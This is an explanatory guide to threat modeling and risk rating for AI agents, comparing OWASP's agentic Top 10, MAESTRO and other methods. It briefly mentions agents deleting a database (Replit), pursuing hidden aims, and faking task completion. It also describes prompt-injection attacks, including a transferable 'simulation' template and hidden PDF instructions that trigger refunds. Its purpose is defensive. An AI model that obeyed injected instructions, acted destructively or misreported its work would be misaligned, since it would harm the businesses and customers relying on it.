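OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), the list took more than a year to develop, with input from over 100 researchers, companies and other contributors. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten risks and names an incident for six of them.

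| Risk | In plain words | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions change what the agent is working towards | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent do more than anyone intended | |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a component that the agent loads while it runs | An exploit of GitHub's tool server |
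| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted text changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards | An attack on Gemini's memory |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | |
| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and does growing damage | |
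| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action | |
| Rogue agents | The agent pursues aims of its own or conceals what it does | Replit |

The names would fit on a card, and the list comes with recommended safeguards, which PHANTOM-B lacks. The list's link to real incidents helps a champion who has to persuade a sceptical product manager. The ninth risk is easy to forget because it can arise from a safeguard, such as having an employee approve refunds.

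Some incidents fit more than one heading. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put the Replit deletion under rogue agents, but a developer could just as well call it tool misuse, since the agent used its database access destructively. The choice of heading hardly matters for finding threats, provided the team also treats OWASP's ten as prompts.

Shostack objects that a team can't learn how its own system will fail from a general list of vulnerabilities. He is referring to OWASP's older list for language models, but the objection also applies to the newer one and to the eight names in PHANTOM-B. A team can use any list as a set of prompts by asking of each item, "How could this happen here?"

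### The seven layers of MAESTRO

MAESTRO takes much longer to work through. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published it in February 2025. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides everything around an agent into seven layers and lists threats for each.

| Layer | Threats listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | 13 | Someone impersonates a legitimate agent |
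| 6. Security and compliance | 7 | An attacker takes over an AI agent that does security work |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | 6 | Logs expose sensitive data |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | 6 | An attacker uses the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency |
| 3. Agent frameworks | 6 | A software library contains malicious code |
| 2. Data operations | 6 | Someone alters stored data |
| 1. Foundation models | 6 | A hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour |

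Five more threats cross layers, for a total of 55. A team divides its system by layer, goes through the threats in each, and looks for attacks that move between layers. It then rates the risks, plans safeguards, puts them in place, and monitors the system.

The third step is the best reason to use MAESTRO. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the servers that run an agent and plants false data in the agent's store, which corrupts the next version of the model. A team that examined the servers, the store and the model separately could miss this chain. Hernan and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in STRIDE. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, argues that STRIDE, PASTA and OWASP's lists cannot follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tool use.

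A little evidence suggests that MAESTRO's layers help find threats that STRIDE misses. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports that an automated tool based on STRIDE, tested on a protocol for payments by agents, at least partly identified 32 of the 48 threats in a catalogue derived from MAESTRO. But the test treated that catalogue as the standard, so it does not show how much the other 16 threats matter. It also relied on a language model to judge the matches.

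Khoo and colleagues object that threat modeling of this kind is "highly complex, especially for developers untrained in cybersecurity", and that its safeguards depend heavily on human oversight. They are referring to an approach from Nvidia, an earlier OWASP white paper and MAESTRO, but not the Top 10. Huang's text supports the complaint about complexity. It is meant for developers as well as security engineers, yet readers have to understand terms such as "membership inference attacks" and "orchestration attacks". Prompt injection, the attack a champion is most likely to have heard of, is not listed in any of the seven layers. Huang names it only in a later section on types of agent, so someone working through the layers would have to recognise it under a label such as "agent goal manipulation".

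Khoo and colleagues are promoting a rival framework, ARC, which is also large. To find risks with ARC, an organisation combines an element of the agent, a way of failing and a resulting harm. The 20 elements (4 components, 3 aspects of design and 13 capabilities) and three ways of failing give 60 combinations before counting the harms. ARC differs in giving most of this work to the organisation, which keeps one register of risks for all its teams. Khoo and colleagues suggest including only risks that academic research or industry case studies support. This spares developers far-fetched entries but excludes threats that nobody has documented yet.

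### One refund, two lists

An invented exercise shows how the two approaches differ. It covers one part of the lamp shop's agent, the path from a customer's PDF warranty form to a refund.

| Problem (invented) | PHANTOM-B prompt | MAESTRO threat |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in the PDF tells the agent to pay | Prompt injection | Agent goal manipulation, agent tool misuse |
| The agent misreads an honest form and refunds the wrong amount | Hallucination | None |
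| The team trusts a sentence in the instructions to stop improper refunds | Anthropomorphization | None |
| Nobody checks a refund before the money leaves | Over-reliance | None |
| Customers who write clumsily get fewer refunds | Biases | None |
| Finance cannot tell which e-mail led to a refund | Non-explainability | Repudiation |
| A specially made PDF runs an attacker's code in the converter | Missing security engineering | Input validation attacks |
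| An update to the converter contains malicious code | Missing security engineering | Supply chain attacks |
| Too many employees can read customers' addresses in the logs | Missing security engineering | Data leakage through observability |
| Someone sends thousands of huge PDFs and the agent stops answering | Missing security engineering | Denial of service |
| A customer claims that an intact lamp arrived broken | None | None |

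PHANTOM-B is better at drawing attention to the team's own decisions and to mistakes that involve no attacker, while MAESTRO is better for the systems around the model. Four of the eleven problems fall under PHANTOM-B's catch-all, "missing security engineering", which is too vague to lead most people to think of a malicious PDF. Shostack expects teams to use STRIDE for these, and STRIDE's categories are more specific. Tampering suggests the altered update, information disclosure the logs, and denial of service the flood of PDFs.

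A fair comparison therefore sets MAESTRO's 55 threats against the 14 prompts in PHANTOM-B and STRIDE combined. In a half-hour discussion, the team could spend just over two minutes on each of the 14 prompts, or about 33 seconds on each of the 55 threats. The shop could quickly dismiss at least 11 of the threats because it has no AI agents that do security work and does not use a marketplace for agents, but the team would still have to skim the rest.

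The table may overstate how effective both lists are, because matching known problems to prompts is easy. A team has to start with a word on a card and think of a problem that nobody has noticed, and only an experiment can show how often people manage that.

### Three methods at a small firm

The closest published test is the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues of the small company's e-mail system, which also produces market reports. They searched the research literature in June 2025, found 337 papers and narrowed them down to eight methods. From these they chose three that suit systems built on generative AI:

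- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups a system's assets under data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool in which the user adds assets such as prompts and trained models to a data flow diagram. It draws threats partly from outside catalogues.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say that three of the system's ten processes use language models, but they analyse four: processing PDFs, processing e-mails, preparing customer records and writing the reports. They compared the results with OWASP's older Top 10, which covers applications that use language models. One of its categories, weaknesses in one kind of database for AI, did not apply.

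| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper output handling (other software trusts the model's output unchecked) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
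| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage (the model reveals its standing instructions) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded consumption (someone runs up huge use of the model) | Found | Found | Found |

All three methods missed five of the nine categories that applied. The AI-as-a-Service framework also missed prompt injection, even though the system reads e-mails and attachments from outside. The lamp shop would have reason to worry about several of these gaps. The shop's PDF converter comes from an outside firm, which is a supply chain risk, and an agent that pays refunds without approval is an example of excessive agency.

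These gaps in the methods don't necessarily mean that people were unaware of the threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues knew about supply chain attacks, since they were checking for them, but none of the three methods had threats or diagram symbols for software from outside suppliers. Because people expect long catalogues to be complete, a team that carefully works through one with such gaps can finish with the impression that it has covered everything, which is a serious drawback.

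The study covers only one system, and the researchers had to decide which OWASP category each threat belonged to. When the match was unclear, they counted the category as missed, so the methods may have done somewhat better than the table suggests. A method could also find a real threat that OWASP's list omits and get no credit for it.

Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods on seven aspects, including how well they identified important threats and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven. But the developers had only read a report on the results, including each method's coverage of the OWASP categories, and had used none of the methods, so their scores for effort are guesses. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), which introduced ThreatFinderAI, does describe people using it to try to recreate a threat model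 that security experts had made for a healthcare platform. The users found the tool easy to use.

ADMIn scored lower than the other two on several aspects, perhaps because one of its three parts covers attacks on models, and this company buys its models from a supplier. All three methods scored lowest on threats involving people's behaviour, such as trusting the system too much.

The developers' comments are more informative than their scores. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. The team had built a system that reads e-mails from outsiders, yet at least one member had apparently not considered that an e-mail could contain instructions. Even a short list would have helped them if it included prompt injection.

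### Cards and imaginary attackers

Neither list in the refund exercise led to the threat of a customer lying about a broken lamp, but methods that start from people might. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared two such methods with STRIDE, and *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) presents the results.

Security Cards is a brainstorming deck from the University of Washington. Its four groups of cards cover an attack's possible effects on people and an attacker's possible motives, resources, and methods. In Mead's procedure, everyone reads both sides of at least one card from each group. They then sort each group by how relevant and risky the cards are for their system, and keep even the ideas that seem unlikely. Shostack designed a card game for threat modeling called Elevation of Privilege, and PHANTOM-B is available as a wallet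 card.

In Persona non Grata, a method from DePaul University, the team invents an attacker and describes the attacker's motives, goals and skills, then the ways he or she could misuse the system. Mead's example is Mike, a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a town and then failed to get a job there. He steals a control computer and sends false commands that release sewage into parks and rivers. Mike is based on a man who did something very similar in Queensland in 2000.

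The lamp shop's team might invent Nora, who likes expensive lamps, has read online that the shop refunds small claims without asking questions, and writes convincing complaints. She has no technical skills and doesn't need any. Once the team has described her, the false claim is hard to overlook.

More than 250 people, from beginners to professionals, took part in the comparison. Each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance app or a drone, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. Mead compared the types of threat the teams reported with a set that professionals had identified.

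| Method | Teams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Teams differed greatly in what they found |
| Security Cards | 23 | Teams found the most types of threat between them, but also differed a lot |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | Teams found a narrower range of threats, but more consistently |

Teams did not report a majority of the valid threats with any of the three methods. The students who used STRIDE on the newspaper system also had low recall, which suggests that the problem was not specific to STRIDE. Teams using some methods never reported certain types of threat. If a champion's team will hold only one session, a method with consistent results may be more useful than one that finds a wider range of threats, because the results of a single session with the cards could be excellent or poor.

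Some methods led teams to many threats that the professionals had not identified. Mead leaves open whether these were false alarms or just unusual ideas, but according to another of the institute's publications, Security Cards produce many false positives. Unusual ideas are worth considering when the system is an agent, because the professionals' experience may not cover agents.

Mead expected a combination of Security Cards and Persona non Grata to give a more complete and consistent picture. The Software Engineering Institute built such a hybrid, but a study of it was inconclusive. The institute also surveyed twelve threat modeling methods, recommended none over the others, and advised choosing according to the project's needs.

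### Fifteen minutes with a look-up list

A catalogue takes less time to use if the developer reads only the parts that apply. In *sAIfe* (Messas, 2024), a method for machine-learning applications, the developer draws the application, identifies its critical areas (user interface, server, database and model), and looks up a ready-made list of threats and solutions for each. Messas contrasts this with STRIDE-AI, a version of STRIDE for machine learning, which gives the developer a word such as "tampering" and one general example. The developer then has to imagine how the threat could occur. Messas found this step harder than any before it, "requiring actual thinking".

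Twelve developers tested sAIfe. Most worked for a multinational company and had junior or mid-level jobs. They watched a ten-minute video about the method and a five-minute video about an application that takes readings from sensors. They then analysed one critical area of the application. Most finished in about 15 minutes and found the method easy, and most rated the suggested threats and solutions as good or very good.

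This shows that developers will accept a look-up list and can use one almost immediately. It doesn't show that they found the right threats, because Messas did not measure what they missed. Ease of use isn't reassuring either, because the students who thought STRIDE was easier tended to find fewer threats. The application was also not an agent.

Messas's own analysis of the same application suggests another weakness. He selected all 18 solutions on the list for the server, all 12 for the database, and all 15 for the model, though seven of those were repeats. The application may have needed them all, but a developer who ends up with the whole list has learned little about that application in particular.

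### Combining a card with a catalogue

For a first session, a team can start with the threats people wrote down individually and then go through PHANTOM-B, with the added question about data. STRIDE can fill in the catch-all. If five minutes remain, the team can invent someone like Nora. This needs little preparation beyond an explanation of prompt injection.

Working alone, the champion can then read OWASP's ten agentic risks and bring back only the threats the team missed. This takes half an hour at three minutes per risk. A second list is worth the time because lists can leave out whole categories, as all three methods did at the small firm. A list by different people is less likely to have the same gaps. At the lamp shop, the OWASP list would probably draw attention to the outside firm's converter and the agent's saved notes. Nobody has tested this combination, and the inconclusive study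 of the institute's hybrid is a reason not to expect too much from it.

MAESTRO makes more sense for a company that trains its own models, runs its own servers or has several agents that exchange messages, because more of the 55 threats apply. Even there, one person with some security training should read the catalogue and cross out the irrelevant entries before anyone else discusses it.

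## Rating and ranking threats by judgement

A first session can leave a team with 20 threats and time to deal with only five. Most teams choose the five by qualitative rating, which means judging likelihood or impact in words or on a short scale instead of measuring it. This takes minutes and needs no data. But the ratings look more exact than they are, and likelihood is especially hard to judge for an AI agent.

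### How ARC turns ratings into a list of work

In Singapore's ARC framework, developers take the risks that apply to their agent from the organisation's register and rate each one from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. For impact, they consider how sensitive the field is, what people use the agent for, how confidential its data is and how much depends on the system. For likelihood, they consider how easily someone could repeat the attack, how much access it would take and how good the organisation's general security is. Khoo and colleagues work through two examples and publish the individual ratings for one of them.

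The organisation then sets a minimum for each rating, and the team only has to add safeguards for risks that reach both minimums.

Both example systems, Researcher and Vibe Coder, are hypothetical. Researcher searches the web and compiles reports. Vibe Coder builds simple web apps for people who cannot program and puts the apps on a test server.

| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum impact | 3 | 3 |
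| Minimum likelihood | 4 | 3 |
| Risks that apply | 38 | 48 |
| Risks kept | 10 | 25 |

The ten risks kept for Researcher lead to 17 safeguards. One of these risks is prompt injection through a malicious website, rated 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood because it has happened in real cases and the attacker needs no access to the system. A larger share of risks is kept for Vibe Coder because it can do more damage and its company, which is more cautious, has chosen a lower minimum for likelihood.

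### What happens when ratings shift by one point

Anyone can use the ratings for Researcher to check how much the result depends on the minimums. The published figures do not quite match, however. The main text counts 38 risks and keeps ten, but the detailed table has 28 entries and marks nine as relevant. The register itself contains only 46 risks, fewer than the 48 that supposedly apply to Vibe Coder. The main text may describe an earlier version. These results use the 28 entries in the table:

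| Change | Risks kept |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Minimum likelihood of 3 instead of 4 | 9 |
| Minimum likelihood of 5 instead of 4 | 4 |
| Every rating one point higher | 10 |
| Every rating one point lower | 4 |

Five of the nine risks have a likelihood of exactly 4, so slightly more optimistic raters would have dropped all five. These five include errors that spread from one agent to another, and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice.

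The list barely grows in the other direction because only one of the 28 entries has a likelihood of 3. Eighteen have a 1 or 2, and nine have a 4 or 5. This distribution is unusual. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on a management blog, cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of responses on five-point scales were 3 or 4. If a company's ratings follow that pattern, most of them are either at the minimum of 4 or one point below it, and the list could change much more than Researcher's does.

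The scales are also easy to misread. Khoo and colleagues describe only the ends of each scale, and they list impact from minimal to catastrophic but likelihood from very likely to very rare, so a reader could easily think that a likelihood of 5 means very rare. They rate the chance that Vibe Coder deletes data at 4 out of 5, citing the Replit deletion, but add that such failures are "relatively rare and not easily reproduced". Someone else who agreed with this assessment might choose a 2. The risk would then fall below the minimum, and the company would not require a safeguard against it.

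Requiring both minimums would lead the researcher's company to ignore a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3, even though an impact of 5 means catastrophic.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of minimums, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Each cell has a label such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a threat labelled medium is not always worse than one labelled low, although people tend to assume it is.

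Suppose a two-by-two matrix combines likelihood, given as a probability, with loss, given as a fraction of the worst possible loss. A threat is low if both numbers are below 0.5, high if both are above 0.5, and medium otherwise.

| Threat | Likelihood | Loss | Label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.95 | Medium | 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | Low | 0.49 × 0.49 ≈ 0.24 |

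A team that follows the labels deals with A first, although B costs about five times as much on average. More cells would make the errors smaller, but each cell would still cover a range of values, so threats near its opposite corners could differ greatly. According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

The labels can even be worse than random if the likely threats are mild and the severe ones are rare. For example, suppose that each threat's likelihood and loss add up to 0.75. If both numbers are below 0.5, the threat is labelled low. Both numbers must then be above 0.25, so the expected loss is more than 0.125. If one number is above 0.5, the threat is labelled medium. The other number must then be below 0.25, so the expected loss is less than 0.125. Every medium threat therefore has a smaller expected loss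 than every low one.

Real threats are never this simple, but the general pattern is common. A lamp shop gets many small false claims but may never have a breach that exposes all its customers.

These examples assume that expected loss is the right measure. A small shop that could not survive the loss in A might reasonably deal with A first. But that decision depends on which losses the shop can bear, which the label "medium" does not show.

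### Multiplying scores, and the end of DREAD

Another common method is to multiply the two ratings, but ratings from 1 to 5 only put things in order. A 4 is worse than a 2, though not necessarily twice as bad.

Suppose each step on the lamp shop's scales stands for a tenfold increase. An impact of 2 means 200 euros and an impact of 5 means 200,000. A likelihood of 1 means once in a hundred years and a likelihood of 3 means once a year. A threat with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 scores 5 and costs an average of 2,000 euros a year. A threat with an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 3 scores 6 and costs an average of 200 euros a year. Multiplying the ratings therefore ranks the cheaper threat first. With tenfold steps, the team should add the ratings instead, but it can only know this if someone has defined the steps.

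The ranking can also depend on whether 1 is the best or the worst rating. According to a summary of research on risk matrices from SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, both conventions are in use, and switching between them can reverse the ranking. For example, if 5 is the worst rating, a threat with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 has a product of 5, and a threat rated 3 for both has a product of 9, so the second is worse. If 1 is the worst rating, the same judgements become 1 and 5 for the first threat and stay 3 and 3 for the second. The products are still 5 and 9, but a lower product is now worse, so the first threat is ranked as worse.

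DREAD, a scoring scheme Microsoft once added to its threat modeling process, had the same problems, but on five scales instead of two. Raters gave each threat a score from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then added the scores. In an invented example, they might score two threats from the lamp shop's agent, deleting every customer record and writing a rude reply at a prankster's prompting.

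| | Deleting all records | Rude reply to a prankster |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 10 | 2 |
| Reproducibility | 2 | 8 |
| Exploitability | 2 | 8 |
| Affected users | 10 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 26 | 27 |

Three of DREAD's five scales rate how easy an attack is, so a disastrous but difficult attack can rank below an easy, minor one. The discoverability scale is also dubious, since a flaw scores lower merely because nobody is likely to notice it yet. Microsoft had dropped DREAD by 2008, after its ratings proved inconsistent and open to endless debate. For agents, even "reproducibility" is unclear, because the same malicious e-mail may work on one run and fail on the next.

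### How much raters disagree

All of this assumes that people at least agree on the ratings. A team can check with Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose the lamp shop's developer and support manager each rate 20 threats as high or low:

| | Manager: high | Manager: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer: high** | 8 | 3 |
| **Developer: low** | 3 | 6 |

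The two raters agreed on 14 of 20 threats, or 70%, but some of that agreement could be due to chance. Each rated 11 threats as high and 9 as low. If they had assigned those ratings at random, they would still have agreed on about (11/20)² + (9/20)² = 50.5% of the threats. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so their agreement is closer to chance than to perfect.

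Nobody seems to have measured how well people rate threats to AI agents by judgement. The best evidence comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for rating known software flaws. A rater answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account, and a formula turns the answers into a severity from 0 to 10. Some security requirements depend on these scores. For example, merchants who accept credit cards are supposed to have no flaws that score above 4.

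*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) compared 73 people's ratings of 30 flaws with those of the experts behind the CVSS standard. Security professionals and students with security training were more accurate than computer science students without it. But the professionals, with a median of six years' experience, were not clearly more accurate than the security students. None of the participants had used this version of CVSS before, so the professionals could not rely on practice with it.

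Regular users disagree too. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 of them for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. Participants had an average of 6.5 years' experience with CVSS. Scoring a flaw includes judging whether it affects anything beyond the component that contains it. For each of the five flaws tested, about 60% of participants answered no and 40% yes. The measure of agreement, which like kappa runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.1 for all five.

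Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed.

Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had called difficult, so raters probably agree more on an average question. They found that years of experience with CVSS made no difference, while people who consulted the official documents as they rated did better. About 30% had never read those documents. This suggests that a team gains more from a written scale that everyone looks at than from a more senior rater.

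The flaws rated in these studies already existed and had written descriptions. Threats to an unfinished agent are vaguer, so I would be surprised if a product team agreed on ratings more closely than the studies' raters did.

Rating likelihood in words is no more reliable than rating it in numbers. Eight to Late cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people interpreted verbal descriptions of probability very differently, even when they had guidelines defining the terms. If a developer takes "likely" to mean 60% and a manager takes it to mean 95%, they can agree that a threat is "likely" without agreeing on how probable it is.

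### Why likelihood is hardest to judge for agents

The likelihood of an attack depends on whether anyone will try it and whether it will work. With an agent, both can change quickly. Attackers can reword a failed e-mail and send it again with almost no effort.

Rating a threat by the chance that a single attempt succeeds underestimates an attacker who can try many times. Suppose a hostile e-mail has a 1% chance of steering the lamp shop's agent, which most people would call unlikely. If an attacker sends 500 such e-mails and each has an independent chance, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The probability passes 50% after 69 e-mails. The shop receives 300 e-mails a day, so it might not notice 500 more spread over a month.

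In practice, the attempts are not independent. Tests that allow several attempts show how far off the simple formula can be:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

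The measurements for the first two models come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and those for Opus 4.5, an older model, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Repetition helps the attacker in every row, but less than the formula predicts, probably because a model resists some kinds of attack almost every time and falls for others quickly, a difference that the average doesn't show.

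A large competition supports this explanation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attack counted only if it caused the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in the agent's reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the successful attacks on Opus 4.5 came from 13 of the 37 scenarios, so its average might greatly overstate the risk to a team whose agent resembles one of the other 24 and understate it for a team whose agent resembles one of the 13.

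In the competition, successes against every model grew roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not run out of weaknesses to find. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, 44% to 81% of the time depending on the model. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker can therefore practise on another system and send the lamp shop a single e-mail that already works well.

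### Which rates a team can look up or measure

Until recently, teams mostly had to guess how easily a model would obey a hostile e-mail, but now they can look up test results. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks: 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, slightly more for Anthropic's models, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

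The difference between 2.3% and 94.3% is large enough to affect which model a team buys. So a likelihood rating for prompt injection is of little use unless the team records the model and version with it. These figures go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that in a spring 2025 competition, a selected set of attacks caused violations in 20% to 60% of cases on the first attempt and in nearly all cases within ten attempts.

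However, the team shouldn't copy such a figure into its own threat model as the chance of an attack, because the result depends heavily on the test. Against Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded in the competition, but 4.7% of single attacks succeeded in the benchmark that The Decoder describes, which used very strong attacks. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with a single message and 24.68% over several messages. Some other models resisted attacks better over several messages than with one. The lamp shop's customers can write as often as they like, so a single-message test would not be enough for the shop.

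No benchmark measures whether anyone will try to attack a lamp shop. Dziemian and colleagues also gave attackers more information than they would normally have, including the full conversation and the exact action to aim for. They describe their rates as an upper limit for attacks in a single turn, not as real-world frequencies.

Mistakes without an attacker are easier to measure, because nobody is adapting to the agent. The lamp shop could run 300 old e-mails through a test copy and count the wrong refunds. If it found none, the true error rate could still be 1%, since an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 e-mails (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 300 e-mails a day, that rate would mean three mistakes a day on average.

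The same reasoning applies to agents that cheat, for instance by making a task look finished when it isn't. The tracker's lowest cheating rate was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan considers even small rates a concern because agents "meet chances like these many times a day".

### The case for rating by judgement anyway

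A team that calculated expected losses to avoid these faults would still be relying on judgement, because it would need a probability for every threat, and for a new agent most of those would be guesses. A guessed probability of 0.37 also looks even more exact than a rating of 2 out of 5. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises matrices but acknowledges that people value their simplicity and use them when they have little or no data, as is the case for most teams with a new agent.

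Rating threats as high, medium or low is faster than scoring them with CVSS. It takes perhaps half a minute per threat, or ten minutes for 20 threats. The CVSS users in the survey took a median of five minutes per flaw. At that rate, 20 threats would take 100 minutes, which is longer than a 90-minute session.

Discussing a rating can be more useful than the rating itself. Suppose the lamp shop's developer rates double refunds as low because he believes the refund tool blocks them, while a colleague from finance rates them as high because she has seen one. When they explain their ratings, the team learns that the tool may not block double refunds after all, and whom to ask about it.

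Ratings also leave a record if people write down their reasons. Readers can tell that the likelihood rating of 4 for Vibe Coder is odd only because Khoo and colleagues explained it.

CVSS users seem to accept this trade-off. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 85% considered the scores inconsistent, yet 80% still found the system useful. One participant liked it "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring. A formula also does not stop people from deciding on the score first. Another participant admitted to choosing an answer arbitrarily to get the low score that seemed right.

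None of this proves that ratings improve decisions. Cox observed in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices do, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated ARC empirically.

### Repairs that cost little

The simplest fix is for everyone to rate the threats alone before discussing them. Otherwise, one confident person can set the rating for the whole group, as the senior engineer did in the security game. Rating alone also saves time. In the kappa example, the developer and the manager need to discuss only the six threats they rated differently, which takes 18 minutes at three minutes each, instead of an hour for all 20. They may still agree on a wrong rating, so it is worth asking for the reason behind any rating that would let the team ignore a threat.

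Another fix is to anchor the scale by tying each point to something people can check. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, gives each of its five likelihood categories a range of probabilities, with each range five times higher than the one before. The lamp shop has no such probabilities for attacks, but it can describe what an attacker would need.

| Rating | Impact (invented) | Likelihood of an attack (invented) |
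|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 100 euros | The attacker needs an employee's help |
| 2 | Up to 1,000 euros, or replies a day late | The attacker has to break into a supplier or the shop's network |
| 3 | Up to 10,000 euros, or one customer's data reaches a stranger | The attacker needs an account and inside knowledge of the agent |
| 4 | Up to 100,000 euros, or many customers' data reaches a stranger | The attacker needs only an order |
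| 5 | More than that, or all customers' data | The attacker needs only the support address |

The right-hand column rates how easy an attack is to attempt, which is not quite the same as how likely it is. But two people can settle a disagreement about ease by checking the one-page description, and the rating does not change whenever the supplier updates the model.

When the team is unsure of a rating, it can write down a range. A trick that produces false refunds could cost the shop anything from 200 euros to the 10,000 calculated earlier, because finance checks refunds only once a month. The team can rate the impact as "2 to 3", which shows the uncertainty that a single number would hide. If the whole range lies above or below the point at which the team would act, nobody needs to narrow it.

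Finally, the team can rank threats by impact and by whether the team could undo the damage, and use likelihood only to set aside attacks that are barely possible. The next table shows five threats to the support agent rated on the anchored scales.

| Threat (invented) | Impact | Likelihood | Product | Can the shop undo it? | Rank by impact and reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update to the PDF converter contains malicious code that copies all customer data | 5 | 2 | 10 | No | 1 |
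| Hidden instructions make the agent e-mail many customers' addresses to a stranger | 4 | 5 | 20 | No | 2 |
| Hidden instructions trigger repeated refunds | 3 | 4 | 12 | Rarely | 3 |
| A customer claims that an intact lamp is broken | 2 | 4 | 8 | Rarely | 4 |
| Someone sends thousands of huge PDFs and replies are a day late | 2 | 5 | 10 | Yes | 5 |

Multiplying the ratings gives the malicious update the same score as a day of late replies. ARC's minimums for Researcher would exclude the malicious update. If the team instead ranked threats by damage to the product, as many of the IBM developers did, the late replies might rank above the leaked addresses, because a leak does not stop the agent from working.

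Ranking by impact favours dramatic threats over smaller, more frequent ones. A team could spend months on a supplier attack that never comes while customers collect false refunds every week. Any ranking also leaves out threats that nobody wrote down. When planning the work, the team still has to consider the effort each fix takes, since an easy fix for the fourth threat may deserve to go ahead of a difficult one for the first.

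Comparing two methods is a quick way to see which ratings matter. In this example, both methods put the leaked addresses and the repeated refunds in the top three, so the team can start on them without settling the exact order. The malicious update's rank changes the most between methods, so the team should spend its remaining discussion time on that threat, starting with what the converter can reach.

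## Choosing safeguards, and knowing when to call a specialist

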